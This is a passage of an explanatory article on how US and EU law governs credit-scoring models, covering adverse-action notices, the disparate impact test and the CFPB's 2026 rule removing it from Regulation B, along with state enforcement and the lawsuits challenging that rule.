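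The withdrawal left most of the circulars' requirements in place, because the circulars never bound lenders by themselves and most of what they required came from Regulation B and its interpretations. Lenders must still give specific reasons and may not omit a principal one, and the automobile example remains. The withdrawal did remove the agency's explicit warning about approximate explanations and its examples of wording that is too vague. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason now has a better chance of defending it, but must still show that the phrase is specific.

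The April 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B also left § 1002.9 unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule. A separate rule on small-business lending, issued on May 1, 2026, did weaken the record that Klein values. It dropped reasons for denial from the data that covered lenders must report, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Businesses keep their right to an explanation, but regulators lose a convenient way to compare explanations across thousands of applications.

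European law now comes closer to entitling applicants to learn what would have changed the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The explanation must show which personal data was used and how, in a form the person can understand. The court suggested that showing how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

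For the invented applicant with high card use, that could mean telling her that typical use would have raised her prediction to 76 percent. An American lender can satisfy Regulation B by listing card use as a reason. But the European right covers automated decisions and requires the person to ask, while an American lender must send a notice even when a loan officer made the decision. The court also ruled that a company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

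## How the disparate impact test applies to credit models

The disparate impact test compares a lender's decisions across groups, so it is better suited than a denial notice to finding a harmful proxy. Regulation B applied the test to every kind of credit until July 21, 2026, and courts still apply it to mortgages and other home-secured loans under the Fair Housing Act.

### The test on the Mac example

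Suppose the two groups of 1,000 people in the invented Mac population are racial groups, and a lender with enough money for 1,200 loans lends only to Mac users.

Anyone challenging the lender must first show a disparity. The lender approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.5. US agencies that enforce employment law treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Analysts often use the same figure for lending, but neither ECOA nor the FHA sets a threshold.

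The lender must then show that its policy meets a legitimate business need, and predicting defaults more accurately counts as one. Lending to 1,200 people at random would lead to about 90 defaults, compared with 80 if the lender chose the Mac users. The lender can make this argument even though it avoids those roughly ten defaults only by giving more of the loans to group A.

The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. For example, a model that uses bank records might also make 1,200 loans with 80 defaults, but approve 66 percent of group A and 54 percent of group B.

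| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Defaults in A and B | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macs only | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| Bank records | 66% | 54% | 0.82 | 30 and 50 | 80 |
| Equal approval | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 27 and 57 | 84 |

The bank records need only be slightly informative. The people this model approves default a little less often than their group as a whole, which offsets the added defaults from lending to more people in the riskier group. If the records cost little to obtain, the lender would have trouble defending the Mac rule.

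The model with equal approval rates is a harder case because its four extra defaults raise the break-even interest rate from 12.5 to 12.9 percent. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC reproduces, a practice was lawful if the business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. A strict reading of "as well" rules out any alternative with more defaults. A challenger would answer that defaults could easily vary by more than four from one year to the next by chance alone.

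### Searching for a fairer model

A careful lender looks for less discriminatory alternatives before anyone sues. Mortgage lenders can measure disparities using the race data they must collect, but other lenders generally have to estimate applicants' race, usually from surnames and addresses.

The lender then trains many versions of its model. One simple method is to leave out a variable, retrain the model, and see whether the disparity shrinks without much loss of accuracy. Another is to change what the computer tries to achieve. Instead of minimizing prediction error alone, it minimizes

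error + λ × disparity,

where the lender chooses λ. At zero, the result is the original model. Larger values narrow the gap between groups, usually at some cost in accuracy. The lender tries many values, tests each model on fresh data, and ends up with a menu like the table above. The search often succeeds because quite different combinations of variables can predict default about equally well.

The finished model doesn't use an applicant's group, and every applicant faces the same cut-off. If the lender set a lower cut-off for group B, that would be disparate treatment.

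Some lenders buy help with this work from companies such as SolasAI, a Philadelphia firm that sells software for reducing bias in credit models. SolasAI is one of the plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the first lawsuit against the new Regulation B. The plaintiffs say that concern about disparate impact has also changed simpler policies, such as how lenders count non-taxable income and treat applicants with criminal records.

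Software can't determine how many extra defaults are reasonable or how long a lender must keep searching. The lender also has to choose whether to measure approvals or interest rates, and a model that helps one protected class may hurt another. Some people may also lose out, as in the example, where 140 fewer members of group A get loans under the bank-record model than under the Mac rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs argue that credit is not a zero-sum game and that removing unjustified barriers helps all borrowers. That can be true when a better model lets a lender make more loans, but not when the lender has a fixed amount to lend.

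### Old scores and new data

In his 2020 Brookings follow-up, Klein asked whether the FICO score would pass the disparate impact test if someone invented it today. He quoted a law review article by Rice and Swesnik, who concluded that existing scoring systems have a disparate impact on people of color. His figures on scores by race imply that if a lender required a score of at least 620, the approval rate for Black applicants would be at most 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. For Hispanic applicants it would be about 0.94 times the white rate, because one in nine Hispanic people scored below 620.

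This is a smaller disparity than in the Mac example, and a stricter cut-off would probably widen it. Klein objects that the inquiry ends for FICO once lenders point out that the scores predict repayment, while a lender with new data has to worry about the whole test. He gives the example of a seemingly harmless detail in the data on German shoppers, where those whose email addresses contained their names defaulted less. But he also cites research by Bertrand and Mullainathan on discrimination against African Americans with distinctively Black names. Some people may therefore have good reason to leave their names out of their email addresses.

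Klein is right that this protects the older method. But a new model that is fairer and equally accurate gives a challenger what they need to contest the old one. If cash-flow data improves on a credit score and narrows the gap between groups, a lender that relies on the score alone has passed up a less discriminatory alternative. If the test were applied evenly, it would push lenders toward the better kinds of new data.

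### Klein's framework of 2020

Klein proposed comparing each new model with the lending system already in use. His graph places the current system at the origin. A model is higher on the graph if it is more accurate and further right if it is less biased.

| Compared with today | Klein's example | His view |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, less biased | Cash-flow underwriting | Usually welcome |
| More accurate, more biased | Using television viewing that reveals race or sex | Do not accept more bias |
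| Less accurate, less biased | California's ban on using sex to price car insurance | Policymakers should decide |
| Less accurate, more biased | A model misled by false data | Everyone should oppose it |

As an example of false data, Klein cited a student loan servicer that wrongly reported 4.8 million Americans as late on their payments. A model trained on such records might look more accurate than it is.

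Klein's graph compares a model with the system it would replace, which may be more biased, so it is harder to reject the model merely for having some bias. The legal test compares a practice with the best reasonable alternative. Suppose a lender replaces the Mac rule with a model that has a ratio of 0.7. This is progress on Klein's graph, but the lender could still lose under the legal test if the bank-record model, with its ratio of 0.82, was available. Klein acknowledges that being less discriminatory than before is no defense under fair lending law.

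Klein does not think a model is justified simply because it falls in the best quarter of his graph. He imagines one that detects illness from doctors' co-payments, searches for cancer treatment and membership in a Facebook group for people with cancer. Because illness often leads to financial trouble, the model could be both more accurate and less biased than today's system, but Klein doubts that the public would want lenders to charge people more for being ill. He also rejects models that add bias, even if they improve accuracy, though he concedes that someone could argue for accepting slightly more bias in exchange for a large gain in accuracy.

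A larger problem is that Klein treats bias as a single quantity. A model could narrow the racial gap but widen the gap between young and old, or raise a group's approvals while making its loans more expensive, and the graph provides no way to combine these effects into one measure.

### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB took a different course from Klein's, proposing in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged on April 22, 2026. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. A neutral-looking factor is illegal only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people because of that trait. The agency also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and barred for-profit lenders from using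 race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs.

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has looked for since *Griggs*. The employment statute covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the FHA makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other protected traits.

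The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself. The CFPB answers that the phrase proves little because the court used it interchangeably with "because of". The Fair Housing Act's section on lending is a bigger problem for the CFPB because, like ECOA, it bans discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015.

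The CFPB's answer depends on an exemption in the same section for appraisers who consider factors other than protected traits such as race. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders openly consider or ask about a protected trait, such as age in a sound scoring system. The distinction is reasonable, although the agency concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote the section.

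The legislative history favors allowing disparate impact claims under ECOA. A 1976 Senate report states that courts and agencies are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and names *Griggs* as a guide. In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but passed neither. The CFPB considers this evidence too weak to outweigh the text. By its count, only two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA, both with little analysis. The Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

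The agency also has a constitutional worry, because a lender that wants to avoid a disparity must look at race and may change its policy based on what it finds. In the example, the lender would choose the bank-record model partly because it approves more of group B. The plaintiffs respond that the CFPB gives no example of racial balancing from the five decades when the test applied under ECOA, and that the Supreme Court limited disparate impact claims in 2015 to avoid this problem.

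The CFPB writes that disparate impact liability may burden AI developers and discourage models that would expand credit. Some developers disagree. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart and the financial data company Plaid, told the agency that the test supports a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination", according to the National Fair Housing Alliance.

The Department of Justice's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reached the same conclusion as the CFPB in June. The department's lawyers wrote the opinion for the Federal Trade Commission.

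### When the model finds the proxy itself

A lender that chooses the Mac rule to keep out group B is still breaking federal law. But a model trained to predict default can select the Mac variable from hundreds of others, perhaps without anyone at the lender noticing. Klein worried most about this kind of proxy. Because nobody intended to disadvantage group B, the exception for intentional proxies probably doesn't apply.

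Suppose the lender runs an audit, learns that the Mac variable has no predictive value within either group, and keeps using it because it saves money. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that standard, knowing about the harm isn't enough to prove intent, though a court might treat the ignored audit as evidence that the business reason was a pretext. Some lenders' groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical disparities alone can't prove intent, but it declined and left the question to the courts.

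A lender may therefore be safer if it never runs the audit. Klein had asked how a bank would find out that its model was turning away graduates of women's colleges, and the effects test gave banks a reason to check. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to test their models. The CFPB refused this too, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

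Correcting a model carries its own risk because the new wording also covers proxies meant to *advantage* a group. The National Fair Housing Alliance cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders may stop looking for fairer policies because they fear the CFPB would call the changes disparate treatment.

### Mortgages and state law

The rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act. But *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the 2015 decision that accepted disparate impact claims under the Act, requires plaintiffs to identify the policy that causes the disparity. When a lender uses a machine learning model, lawyers can argue over whether that policy is a single variable or the whole model. Such cases continue, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court revived a class action over Navy Federal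 Credit Union's mortgage lending (ABA Banking Journal, *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices*, 2026).

The Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed in January to repeal its 2013 disparate impact rule, which describes what each side must prove. The repeal would leave those standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). It was still a proposal when NCLC discussed it in mid-2026. A final repeal could not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, because the court was interpreting the statute, not HUD's rule.

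State law matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, so an applicant's protection from an unintended proxy now depends partly on where they live. Every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate the state's law.

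Massachusetts has already applied this approach to an AI model. In July 2025, it reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over the company's models and denial notices. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college as an input. According to the state, using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. A college's default rate gives a lender some information about repayment, but a lender that uses it is also judging applicants by who else went there. To win under an intent test, the state would have had to prove that Earnest chose the variable to harm those groups. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

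### The lawsuits

Applicants can also still argue that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, whatever Regulation B now states. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so the CFPB's reading of ECOA doesn't bind them. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment for the defendants on a disparate impact claim, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026). The Chamber had asked the court to hold that ECOA allows no such claims, but it reports only that the court upheld the judgment.

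Two lawsuits challenge the rule directly. In one, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, SolasAI and BLDS, a firm that analyzes lending data, sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. SolasAI and BLDS also have a commercial interest, since they say they have already lost work because of the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Howell set deadlines of December 22, 2026, for the plaintiffs' next brief and January 12, 2027, for the CFPB's last one.

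The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. Rouzer reports that it challenges the same three parts of the rule and that NCLC is helping to represent the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs could win without a ruling on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. In the Washington case, they also argue that the CFPB gave the public too little time to comment, failed to weigh costs and benefits properly, and acted under a director with no lawful authority. A judge could strike down the rule on any of these grounds alone. If Howell does decide the disparate impact question, Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well agree with the CFPB.
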